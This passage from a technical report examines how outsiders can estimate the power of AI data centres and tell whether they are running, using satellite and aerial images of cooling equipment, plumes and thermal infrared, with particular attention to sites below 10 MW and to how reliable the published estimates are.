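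Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity and found its estimates nearly perfect. In others it had only a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips, and the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the errors were larger before the group tuned the model using the reference data, so this range shows how well the model fits sites used to tune it, and errors could be larger at new sites.

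At two large campuses, the spread of power estimates can be compared with other evidence. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the Federation of American Scientists gives Epoch AI's estimates as roughly 200 to 500 MW and the published capacity as 300 MW. The Federation considers the two consistent, but the range is so wide that many other capacities would also fit. In Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power per building, some based on cooling equipment and others on chips or direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

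All these checks come from sites far above 10 MW, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for small ones. Even so, an error of a factor of 1.4 would be acceptable for many purposes, since the uncertainty about the chip generation is larger.

### The wrong machine, or none

The formulas work only if the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. Epoch AI mistook the outdoor machines at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the tower formula gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts considered that unrealistic for a building of its size, and later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which release heat through dry coils.

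Applying the tower formula to a dry machine overestimates its capacity by several times, because a tower releases three and a half to four times as much heat per square metre of fan as a dry cooler, based on the figures in the previous section. Condensers are also dry machines, so the formula overestimates their capacity too.

The mistake was obvious at Fairwater because the estimate was so large, but it would not be at a small site. If an analyst mistook 1 MW of dry coolers for cooling towers and estimated 4 MW, the result would look reasonable for a building of almost any size. The analyst would need a sharper image, a permit or a side view to notice the mistake.

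Overhead photographs of some buildings show no cooling machines to identify. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious outdoor fans, so its cooling is hard to analyse from directly above, and Epoch AI leaves the design outside the scope of its cooling model. For these buildings, Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence, such as permits and company statements.

An overhead photograph can also fail to show the cooling at small sites that draw outdoor air through the walls or release their heat into a river. A roof without fans is therefore weak evidence that a building contains no computers.

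### Installed capacity is not use

A photograph rarely shows whether a machine is running, so all these estimates are of *installed capacity*, which is only an upper limit on the load.

The gap between capacity and use can last for months. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building in Vineland with a reported start-up date of October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 showed its rooftop cooling fully installed, but SynMax judged from thermal evidence that the building was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so its account deserves some caution, but the sequence is ordinary because builders have to install cooling before anyone can switch on the servers. An analyst who counted only the fans would have wrongly concluded that the site was using 50 MW.

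Spare machines cause a different error, which tends to be larger at small sites. If a large campus needs 20 chillers and buys two spares, counting all 22 overstates the load by 10%. A 1 MW site may need just one chiller, so a single spare would double the count. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 doesn't cover an error of that size. An observer can guess that one of two identical machines is a spare but can't confirm it from a photograph.

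A chiller on the roof of an office or university building may cool lecture halls as well as a server room. Its capacity is then an upper limit on their combined cooling.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI hardware and its governance, were sceptical in 2024 that satellite images could reveal much about a site's chips or power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that no image shows the chips indoors, and it recommends treating results from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use. It still values the images as an independent check on what companies announce.

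### How sharp the picture has to be

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Federation finds 50 centimetres enough to show the main features of a large site, such as halls, substations, rows of generators and cooling towers. The small fans on air-cooled chillers generally become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. Epoch AI likewise recommends 30 centimetres or finer for counting the fans on each machine.

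The reason is the number of pixels each object fills. The table uses the sizes given earlier and includes the free 10-metre images from the European satellite Sentinel-2.

| Object | Width | Pixels at 30 cm | Pixels at 50 cm | Pixels at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building of 2,000 m², if square | 45 m | 150 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Shipping container, lengthwise | 12 m | 40 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Fan on an Omaha cooling tower | 5.5 m | 18 | 11 | 0.6 |
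| Fan on a small tower for 1 MW | 1.5 m | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Fan on a dry cooler (assumed size) | 0.9 m | 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

To count the fans in a row, an analyst needs at least two pixels for each fan and the gap beside it, or neighbouring fans blur together. If the fans' centres are 1.2 metres apart, an image with 50-centimetre pixels gives 2.4 pixels for each fan and gap, which is barely enough in theory and probably too few in a real image with haze and shadows. An image with 30-centimetre pixels gives four. If the fans blur together, the analyst can still measure the machine's length, but will find it harder to tell a chiller from a dry cooler or a generator.

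A recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. That is affordable for one suspect building, but searching a city of 1,000 square kilometres would cost about $15,000 even at the lowest price, and probably more for the sharpest images. Clouds can also delay a new image. Google Earth offers older sharp images for free, but users cannot choose the date.

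Aircraft and drones take much sharper pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these craft can resolve details of about a centimetre and view a building from the side, but need access to the airspace, which a state can refuse. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been dealing with permits for 15. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. The turbines generated electricity, but local residents could compare their number with a permit, as an observer could do with cooling equipment.

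### Finding a site that nobody has pointed out

Epoch AI usually learns where to look for a data centre from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, and then uses satellite images to find the exact site. It recognises a modern AI data centre by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguishes it from a warehouse or factory of similar shape.

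The other two features, generators and a substation, are also less useful at small sites. A 1 MW site may need only one or two generators, as a hospital might, and can usually take its power through a transformer no bigger than a garden shed. A photograph of a small site may therefore show one ordinary cooling machine, one ordinary generator and no substation.

Epoch AI also uses the free Sentinel-2 images to see when builders clear land and put up walls. This works for a new campus on open ground, but not when someone installs servers in an existing building, which is how the Federation of American Scientists expects many smaller data centres to be set up. The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably find even hyperscale data centres, those of at least 50 to 100 MW, without some idea of where they are, because the buildings can look too generic.

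Even so, the coverage of Epoch AI's list has grown quickly. According to 404 Media, the list covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing that chip makers had delivered worldwide in November 2025. By 6 November 2026 the estimate had risen to 45%, although Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. This is a share of computing power, and a few giant campuses account for much of it. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed only 75 sites in August 2026. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses the data, counts 86, including three in China, and attributes the low number to what anyone can verify from open sources.

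The list provides little information about small sites, by design. Epoch AI prioritises sites with the most computing power, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States, and it mostly leaves out those that began operating before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could together provide a significant amount of AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW. Most of those probably hold few or no AI chips, but anyone searching for undeclared sites would have to sort through them and every other building with similar equipment.

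### The same search at 10, 1 and 0.1 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size the cooling equipment stops looking unusual. They compare the equipment they expect at each of three sizes with a 2018 US government survey of commercial buildings.

| IT power | Cooling equipment they expect | Share of US commercial buildings with that type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
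| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any kind: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

A 10 MW site fits into about 2,000 m², but cooling towers are common only on buildings at least nine times that size, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard an array of towers beside such a small building as an anomaly. They add that tall towers standing on the ground look different from the smaller packages on the roofs of some commercial buildings, and that such towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

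The 3% of smaller buildings that have a tower amount to 30,000 in every million. Very large buildings are rare, so most buildings with a tower are probably in the smaller group. Searching for towers alone would therefore flag far too many buildings, so an observer also has to consider tower size. A typical large tower can reject 7 to 8 MW of heat, so a 10 MW site would need two, plus any spare, while an office of 2,000 m² would need a very small one or none.

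The bigger weakness is that a 10 MW site need not have towers. It could instead use dry coolers, with more than 100 fans on 140 to 230 m² of roof or ground, or air-cooled chillers like the one in the catalogue, with 90 fans across five machines. New chips can run with warmer coolant, which makes dry coolers practical in more places, so the survey figures for towers will apply to fewer new sites. A hundred fans beside a 2,000 m² building would still be conspicuous in a 30-centimetre image, but because of their number rather than their type.

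For 1 MW sites, Koopmanschap and Barten looked at reference designs by the equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider Electric. These designs use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same long, box-shaped chillers. The survey found central chillers on 3% of buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a chiller plant on a small or medium-sized commercial building is unremarkable.

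That conclusion, based on the type of machine, seems too strong for some buildings. An analyst could also compare the amount of cooling with the floor area. As a rough rule, an office needs about 100 watts of cooling per square metre on a hot day. A 2,000 m² office would therefore need 200 kW, or about two chiller fans at 111 kW of cooling per fan. The same building filled with 1 MW of computing would need nine. A building with four or five times the usual number of fans might deserve a closer look, although supermarkets, cold stores and many factories would also stand out.

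The comparison is of little use in a large building. An office of 20,000 m² needs 2 MW of cooling, or 18 fans, for its ordinary occupants. Adding 0.1 MW of computing would require one more fan, and adding 1 MW would bring the total to 27 fans, which is still within the range that differences in climate, glass and spare capacity could produce.

A whole 0.1 MW site fits into a container 12 metres long. Vertiv sells one at about this scale with two to six cooling units and their outdoor condensers. Packaged units of this kind are on 43% of US commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive sign left on the outside, which seems right judging by cooling equipment alone. A container with condensers might draw attention in an empty field, but it would not in a yard full of containers or beside a telephone exchange.

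Aerial photographs show all these machines in more detail, but the same argument applies to them. If the machine is an ordinary air conditioner, the extra detail doesn't reveal whether it cools AI computers.

### Where the 10 MW line comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite surveillance as reliable above 10 MW and doubtful below. Besides the survey, they rely on one experiment, the *Data Center Classifier*, which the AI researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier is a program that sorts images by whether they show a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A note on the smallest described it as a small university cluster.

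Four misses are weak evidence of how well such a program works on small sites in general. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time (0.5<sup>4</sup>), and one that could find 30% would do so 24% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only detection rates above about 53%. The program may find almost none of the sites below 10 MW, or as many as half.

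The size below which the program misses sites is just as uncertain. The largest site it missed was 3.2 MW, every site it found was over 10 MW, and it wasn't tested on any in between. The limit could therefore be 4 MW or 10 MW. This difference matters a lot here because it covers the upper half of the range of small sites.

A perfect score above 10 MW is strong evidence only if the sample was large. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in their summary of the result. If there were 10, finding all of them would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. With 50, the lower limit would be 94%. They also give no rate of false alarms in the summary, which matters as much in a search because a program that labelled every building a data centre would also find all the large ones.

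Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that scale but does not establish the smallest detectable size. With more effort, analysts might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume in their figures that nobody has tried to conceal the site. With active concealment, they cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

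### Newer classifiers

Attempts to detect data centres automatically date back to at least 2016. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between groups of examples, to recognise data centres in satellite images. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still considered automatic detection mostly conceptual, because it would need many training images and data centres are hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings.

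The most relevant newer test is *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, September 2026). It uses 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure around the world, including data centres, airports, railway stations, power plants and wastewater plants. Each image covers 600 by 600 metres at a resolution of 10 metres, and the labels come from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. *Infra-Bench CLS* tested seven *foundation models*, large neural networks that other researchers had already trained on huge collections of images. It divided the globe into blocks of 200 by 200 kilometres and used separate blocks for training and testing, so that a model could not score well just because its training images came from the same area.

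The best model reached an F1 score of 77.6% for data centres. The F1 score combines the share of real data centres that the model finds with the share of its "data centre" labels that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss more than one in five data centres, and more than one in five of those labels would be wrong. Three other models scored between 67.7% and 71.4%. Guthrie and colleagues were surprised that the best model had been trained on ordinary web photographs instead of satellite images.

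Data centres came third among the ten types of infrastructure in the results, behind airports and railway stations, which is encouraging for the use of free images. The models cannot have recognised them by their cooling fans, because at 10 metres per pixel, all the dry coolers for a 1 MW site would cover less than a quarter of one pixel. They must have used larger features, perhaps the shape and brightness of the roof, the spacing of the buildings or the surrounding land. A small site in an ordinary building may have none of these features.

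The test was also easier than a real search. The models had to choose among types of infrastructure, such as data centres, railway stations and storage tanks, with no category for warehouses, supermarkets or office blocks. We therefore don't know how many false alarms they would produce in a city. Even if a model wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary buildings, searching a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. Pilz and Heim estimate that the whole world has only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, though they consider this likely to be an undercount.

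The labels also limit the result. OpenStreetMap contains data centres that a volunteer has already recognised, and these are probably easier to spot than unmarked ones. Guthrie and colleagues report their scores by infrastructure type and sector, not by site size, so the 77.6% can't be used to confirm or revise the 10 MW threshold. They recommend testing higher-resolution images next. A useful test for small AI sites would need images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, a few hundred known sites between 0.1 and 10 MW, and many more shops, hospitals and factories with the same chillers on their roofs.

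## How can outsiders tell that the cooling is running?

A photograph of cooling equipment usually shows only installed capacity, so an observer who wants to know whether a site is in use has to look for a plume or warm surfaces. Observers have used both signs to tell that nuclear plants releasing hundreds of megawatts were running. Far less evidence shows that the signs work below 10 MW, and the best-known thermal images of data centres come from companies that sell such images.

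### Why a cooling tower makes a cloud

The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises ever more steeply as the air gets warmer. A kilogram of air can hold about 3.8 grams at 0°C, 9.0 grams at 12.5°C and 20.1 grams at 25°C. The air leaving a tower has just passed through falling water, so it is nearly saturated, meaning it carries almost as much vapour as it can.

Outside, this air mixes with the air around it. If equal masses mix, the temperature and vapour content both end up halfway between those of the two streams, but the most vapour the mixture can hold is less than the average of the two streams' limits. For streams at 0°C and 25°C, the mixture's limit is 9.0 grams, while the average is about 12. The mixture can therefore contain more vapour than its limit, a state called *supersaturation*. The excess condenses into droplets, which form the visible plume.

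The table shows the same exhaust on two different days.

| | Cold, damp day | Hot, dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Tower exhaust | 25°C, saturated, 20.1 g/kg | 25°C, saturated, 20.1 g/kg |
| Outdoor air | 0°C, 80% humidity, 3.0 g/kg | 38°C, 15% humidity, 6.2 g/kg |
| Half-and-half mixture | 12.5°C, 11.5 g/kg | 31.5°C, 13.1 g/kg |
| Most it can hold | 9.0 g/kg | 29.7 g/kg |
| Plume | Yes | No |

On the cold day, each kilogram of the mixture contains 2.5 grams more vapour than it can hold. Only about 1 gram condenses, because condensation releases heat and the warmer mixture can hold more vapour, but the resulting cloud is still thicker than most fog. It disappears once each kilogram of exhaust has mixed with about 12 kilograms of outdoor air. On the hot day, the mixture contains less than half the vapour it could hold, so no cloud forms, and none would form if the exhaust and outdoor air mixed in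 any other proportion.

Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, calculated how far such plumes extend from a large tower 30 metres across at the top. At 20°C and 80% humidity, the plume would be about 50 metres long on a sunny afternoon, when rising air currents mix it quickly, and 500 metres long in the still air after a clear night. At 50% humidity, the lengths would be 20 and 200 metres.

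A small tower for 1 MW needs a fan about 1.5 metres across, a twentieth of that width. If plume length shrinks in proportion to fan width, which is a rough assumption, the plume would be 2.5 to 25 metres long at 80% humidity and 1 to 10 metres at 50%. A satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels could show most of these plumes, but the free images with 10-metre pixels could not.

### What a missing plume means

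A visible plume is good evidence that a tower is releasing heat at that moment. The absence of a plume is usually weak evidence that the tower is off, because the weather may be too warm or too dry for one to form. Zhang and von Hippel expected this problem at Israel's Dimona reactor, which has an estimated power of about 70 MW and a cooling tower with two vents. The reactor is in a desert, so a satellite image taken while the tower is running could easily show no plume.

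Some towers are also designed to produce less of a plume. These *plume-abating* towers heat the moist exhaust or mix it with drier air before it leaves, and owners install them to keep fog off nearby roads and runways. Zhang and von Hippel warned that mixing in outdoor air would greatly reduce a tower's cooling capacity unless that air was very dry, so most operators have little reason to do it where fog would not affect neighbours.

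The absence of a plume is stronger evidence that a cooling tower is idle when another tower nearby has one. On the morning of 5 February 2000, a commercial satellite photographed the 16 cooling-tower cells of a uranium enrichment plant near Lanzhou, China. None had a plume, but in the same image vapour was rising beside a nearby coal-fired plant. The weather was evidently cold or damp enough for plumes, and Zhang and von Hippel concluded that the enrichment plant was not running.

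Most small sites probably have no tower and so never produce a plume. There an observer has to rely on other signs.

### Reactors and enrichment plants

Zhang and von Hippel examined whether satellites could verify compliance with a proposed treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Several countries had announced that they had stopped production, and satellites offered a possible way to check without sending inspectors. The plants release so much heat that their cooling systems are an obvious place to look.

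Zhang and von Hippel's main evidence for plumes is a declassified photograph that an American Corona spy satellite took on 15 September 1971. It shows 14 cooling towers at Seversk in Siberia. Six probably served a 1,200 MW reactor and the other eight a 1,900 MW reactor, and each tower could release about 200 to 250 MW of heat. At a resolution of about 1.8 metres, the photograph clearly shows vapour inside the tops of the running towers, with thinner plumes above. Zhang and von Hippel judged that the commercial satellites launched from 1999, with 1-metre pixels, would show such towers about as clearly.

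Infrared images from Landsat-5, an American government satellite, have shown warm roofs at the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. The plant typically drew about 1,000 MW and occupied three buildings of 11 to 13 hectares each. Compressors inside pushed hot uranium gas through thousands of stages, and fans blew the warm air out through roof vents. In an image from March 1994, all three roofs were clearly warmer than the land around them. In one from February 1991, the roofs were much fainter, probably because of a brisk wind, although plumes from the cooling towers showed that the plant was running.

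The method became less reliable as the plants became smaller.

| Plant | Heat | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, United States | About 1,000 MW | Warm roofs in infrared, and plumes |
| Seversk, Russia | 200 to 250 MW per tower | Vapour in and above the towers |
| Lanzhou, China | Up to 86 MW | No warm roof in 1989, but it may have been shut |
| Khushab reactor, Pakistan | 40 to 70 MW | Plumes barely visible over some vents |
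| Almelo, Netherlands | 2.3 to 6.8 MW | No convincing infrared signal in 1992 |

Almelo, the last of these plants, is the most relevant to small AI sites. It enriches uranium with centrifuges, which need about a tenth as much electricity as the older method. Zhang and von Hippel put the capacity of its first plant at 200,000 units of enrichment work a year, at 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours per unit, which averages out to the 2.3 to 6.8 MW in the table. The building measured about 120 by 120 metres, the size of one Landsat-5 infrared pixel. Bhupendra Jasani and his co-workers examined the 1992 image and thought that the plant might not have been running, but that its roof was more likely too cool to detect.

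Zhang and von Hippel also considered Pakistan's centrifuge plant at Kahuta, which they estimated at 0.1 to 0.5 MW. It would fill only 5 to 10% of a Landsat-5 pixel, and they saw no way to monitor it with the infrared satellites then available to the public.

An AI site is more compact than a centrifuge plant. A 10 MW site can fit into about 2,000 m², or 5 kilowatts per square metre, almost twice the figure at Portsmouth. But very little of that heat leaves through the roof. Computers need a room at perhaps 25 to 30°C, and an insulated roof above such a room is hardly warmer than an office roof. Almost all of the heat leaves through the outdoor cooling machines, which cover a much smaller area, so an infrared sensor has to distinguish those machines from their surroundings.

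Both authors regarded satellites as a supplement to inspections. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, expected them to help most at plants that a country had declared closed, where any sign of operation would be suspicious. At a plant allowed to run, heat could not show whether its product was meant for weapons. Similarly, warm coolers would be suspicious at an AI site that was supposed to be switched off, but they could not show whether a site allowed to serve models was training them.

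### What an infrared sensor sees

The warmer an object is, the more thermal infrared it emits. At ordinary temperatures, most of this radiation has wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, about 20 times as long as those of visible light. Air lets through much of the radiation between 8 and 14 micrometres, so a satellite can measure it unless clouds block it.

Warm air is almost invisible to such a sensor. As Zhang and von Hippel explain, gas molecules emit only at particular wavelengths, and the same kinds of molecules higher in the atmosphere absorb most of that radiation. Solid surfaces and water droplets emit at all wavelengths in the range, including those that pass through the atmosphere. A dry cooler that releases 1 MW sends up about 83 m³ of warm air every second, but a satellite mainly detects the coil, fan blades and metal casing, which the heat has also warmed.

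A sensor records one average for each pixel. If a warm object fills only part of the pixel, its effect shrinks in proportion:

apparent warming = temperature difference × area of object / area of pixel

If the cooling machines at a 1 MW site had 30 m² of surface facing the sky, 10 K warmer than the roof around them, they would raise the reading of a 100-metre-wide Landsat pixel, which covers 10,000 m², by only 0.03 K. A pixel 3.5 metres wide covers 12.25 m². If the machines formed a square, they would fill at least 61% of one such pixel wherever the pixel grid fell, and could fill it completely, so that pixel would read 6 to 10 K warmer.

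A 10 MW site with ten times the surface would raise the Landsat pixel's reading by 0.3 K. A 0.1 MW site would raise it by 0.003 K, and even in a 3.5-metre pixel its machines could raise the reading by at most about 2.4 K.

### The sensors now in orbit

*Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) lists Landsat, ECOSTRESS and SDGSAT-1 among the commonly used thermal sensors. The table also includes the European Sentinel-3 satellites, which monitor oceans and land at low resolution, and HotSat-2, which has a much higher resolution. The last column uses the machines from the 1 MW example.

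| Sensor | Pixel width | Infrared band | Revisit time | Apparent warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-3 | 1 km | Longwave | About a day | 0.0003 K |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | Longwave | 16 days each, 8 together | 0.03 K |
| ECOSTRESS, on the space station | About 70 m | Longwave | Irregular, typically a few days | 0.06 K |
| SDGSAT-1 | 30 m | Longwave | About 11 days | 0.3 K |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Mid-wave | At most about twice a day | 6 to 10 K |

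Clouds reduce the number of useful images from all of these satellites. Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over a place about 46 times a year. If half the passes are cloudy, an analyst gets about 23 images, perhaps with none for several weeks in winter. *HeatMat* (2026), a program that simulates city surface temperatures, compared its results for a district of Detroit with a single Landsat image from July 2024. It calculated temperatures for squares 3 metres wide, a level of detail Landsat cannot provide.

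HotSat-2, owned by the British company SatVu, was launched on 30 March 2026 and was operational by July, according to *HOTSAT-2*, a page in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) reports that SatVu plans ten satellites with up to 20 visits a day, or about two for each satellite. The revisit time in the table is based on that figure, but a single satellite may not achieve it everywhere.

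HotSat-2 produces sharp images partly because it measures short infrared wavelengths. Teague and colleagues put its band at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, less than half the wavelength that Landsat measures. A telescope has to be wider to get the same resolution at a longer wavelength. From the satellite's altitude of 512 km, resolving 3.5 metres takes a telescope about 0.6 metres wide at 4 micrometres, but about 1.6 metres wide at 11 micrometres. Military satellites can carry larger telescopes. Zhang and von Hippel cite reports that some American ones resolve 10 centimetres in visible light, which would allow a resolution of about 2 metres in the thermal infrared. A treaty verifier with help from an intelligence agency might therefore see details that the public satellites cannot show.

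### The background is a bigger problem than the sensor

In theory, the heat from a 10 MW site is near the limit of what older instruments could measure. According to Zhang and von Hippel, ASTER, a sensor launched in 1999 with 90-metre pixels, could distinguish temperatures 0.2 K apart. The machines at a 10 MW site would raise the reading of one such pixel by about 0.37 K. But neighbouring pieces of land usually differ by more than that for other reasons, so a 0.37 K difference would not by itself show that the machines were running.

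One reason is *emissivity*, a measure of how strongly a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator at the same temperature. Zhang and von Hippel give values between 0.85 and 1 for most non-metallic surfaces. By their formula, a 1.3% difference in emissivity looks like a temperature difference of 1 K. Resurfacing part of a roof could therefore change a pixel's apparent temperature more than a 10 MW computing site would.

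Low emissivity can also hide a machine's warmth, even in a sharp image. If a roof is at 27°C with an emissivity of 0.95 and a machine is at 37°C with an emissivity of 0.85, the formula makes the machine look only 1 K warmer than the roof instead of 10 K. The true reading would be somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out sky radiation that the machine reflects. In the mid-wave band, radiation increases more steeply with temperature, so the same difference in emissivity would cancel only about a quarter to a third of the 10 K difference. The drawback is that shiny surfaces reflect some mid-wave radiation from the sun during the day.

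The sun causes larger errors still. A dark roof can exceed 60°C on a summer afternoon, while a running dry cooler in 30°C air has surfaces at perhaps 40°C. The cooler would then look like a cold patch, and so would an idle one in the shade. At night the roof radiates heat to the sky and may become colder than the air, so a running cooler stands out. HotSat-2 crosses the equator around noon and midnight, and the midnight images should be much more useful.

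A dry cooler is easiest to see in infrared on a winter night, when it is also hardest to hear. Operators slow the fans when the air is cool, and if the cooler moves half as much air for the same heat, the air leaves 20 K warmer than it came in instead of 10 K. Most offices need little cooling on winter nights, so a machine that is still warm at midnight in January suggests an unusual building. The observer would still have to rule out cold stores, supermarkets and ordinary server rooms, which also run all night.

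### The images that companies have released

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) published a thermal image, with 3.5-metre pixels, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says that rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat patterns, which show which parts of the site are active. It also says the image shows activity in near real time.

The date of the image makes that last claim doubtful. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, reports that SatVu most likely took it in 2023. SatVu's only satellite at the time, HotSat-1, worked from June to December of that year, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, so the image was probably at least two years old when the public saw it. SatVu did not name the mine, but the article suggests it is the one Riot Platforms operates in Rockdale, which uses 700 MW, 70 times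 as much as the largest site counted as small. SatVu also released no power records that could be used to check whether the parts it called dormant were idle.

The image does show that a satellite can distinguish separate machines by their heat. This depends more on the size of the machines than on the size of the site, and a chiller at a 1 MW site may be as large and warm as one of the hundreds at a big installation. But an analyst can compare many similar machines in one image of Rockdale, while a small site may have just one or two, and only the roof to compare them with.

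SatVu has since offered a somewhat better test, though not at a data centre. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), HotSat-2 detected activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. The government's announcement gives the claim some independent support. However, a refinery has furnaces at hundreds of degrees, which make it much easier to see in infrared than a dry cooler.

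SynMax flew a drone over the Vineland site on 9 March 2026 and found the rooftop cooling machines on the 50 MW building uniformly cold, thermal evidence that the building was not yet running. Industry data also listed a second building on the site as operational, but the flight showed little more than its steel frame. SynMax had already suspected a delay because its own model put the first building's earliest possible start at 24 December 2025.

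Uniform frames and cold machines at one moment don't prove that a building has never run. But some equipment at a finished 50 MW data centre should be warm at almost any hour, so the result is fairly persuasive. The method would miss more during the first months of operation. If operators were testing 1 MW of servers in a building with 50 MW of cooling, only a few machines might be warm, and only slightly. SynMax published no images of the same machines in operation, which would have shown how warm they get.

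Nobody seems to have published an independent thermal test at AI sites of known power between 0.1 and 10 MW. The closest match in heat output is the 1992 image of Almelo, but its sensor's pixels were about 34 times as wide as those of HotSat-2. A drone with a good thermal camera would very probably show whether a 1 MW cooler was running, since it can resolve each fan, but someone has to choose the building first.

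### Measuring the air instead

An observer on the ground can measure the warm air that satellites miss. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the first study to measure air temperatures directly upwind and downwind of data centres. The researchers chose four sites near Phoenix. Wiss' *Data Centers Are Raising Neighborhood Temperatures, New Research Shows* (2026) puts the sites at 36 to 169 MW and describes them as mainly air-cooled.

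Construction Dive reports that the air leaving the condensers was 14 to 25°F, or about 8 to 14 K, warmer than the surrounding air. That fits the 10 K assumed for dry machines in the calculations above. In neighbourhoods about 500 metres away, the air was 0.7 to 2.2 K warmer than it would otherwise have been.

The exhaust temperature depends on how much air the fans move per kilowatt, so it should be about the same at a small site. Someone beside the fence of a 1 MW site with a thermometer or a thermal camera might well detect the heat. Farther away, a smaller site causes less warming. If we take the largest warming in the study, assume that it came from the smallest site at full power and scale it down in proportion to power, a 10 MW site would warm the air 500 metres away by about 0.6 K and a 1 MW site by about 0.06 K. A cloud passing over the sun can change the temperature by more than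 that. Ground measurements can therefore help check a particular building, but not search a city for unknown ones.

### Do data centres warm the land around them?

Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) made a much larger claim in *The data heat island effect*, which appeared in March 2026. They reported that the land surface around data centres became 2.07°C warmer on average after the centres opened, with increases at individual sites from 0.3 to 9.1°C. They found an average warming of 1°C as far as 4.5 km away and some effect up to 10 km. If waste heat caused this, free satellite data might reveal quite small sites. The paper calls its data centres "AI hyperscalers", but Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, points out that most were facilities of about 10 to 20 MW built before the AI boom.

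Marinoni and colleagues used temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors between 2004 and 2024, processed to a 500-metre grid. They started with more than 11,000 data centres and kept 8,472 outside dense urban areas to reduce the influence of traffic and factories. For each site, they removed the seasonal pattern and compared the temperature in the month of opening with the average over earlier months. The method they describe has no control sites (similar places without a data centre), so it can't separate the heat of the servers from other changes in the same area.

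A rough energy balance suggests that waste heat is an unlikely cause. When a surface at about 27°C warms by 1 K, it radiates about 6 W more per square metre. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 km², so keeping all of it 1 K warmer takes at least 380 MW, even if wind carries none of the heat away. A data centre of 10 to 20 MW releases only about a fortieth to a twentieth of that.

Judge, who writes for the Uptime Institute, a body that serves the data-centre industry, attributes the warming to concrete roofs and car parks, which absorb sunlight. David Smeulders, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, said in IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming* (2026) that the study seemed robust, but he raised a similar doubt because large complexes replace vegetation that would have kept the ground cooler.

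Changed land cover doesn't fully explain the result either. One building and its car park cannot warm the ground 4.5 km away, unless a whole district was built at the same time. Builders also clear the land and pour the concrete a year or more before a data centre opens, so if new land cover caused the warming, a comparison with the previous 12 months should show much less of it than one with the previous ten years. Marinoni and colleagues found almost the same increase for both, 2.03 and 2.12°C. Wrong opening dates or a side effect of the data processing might have contributed, but nobody has established this.

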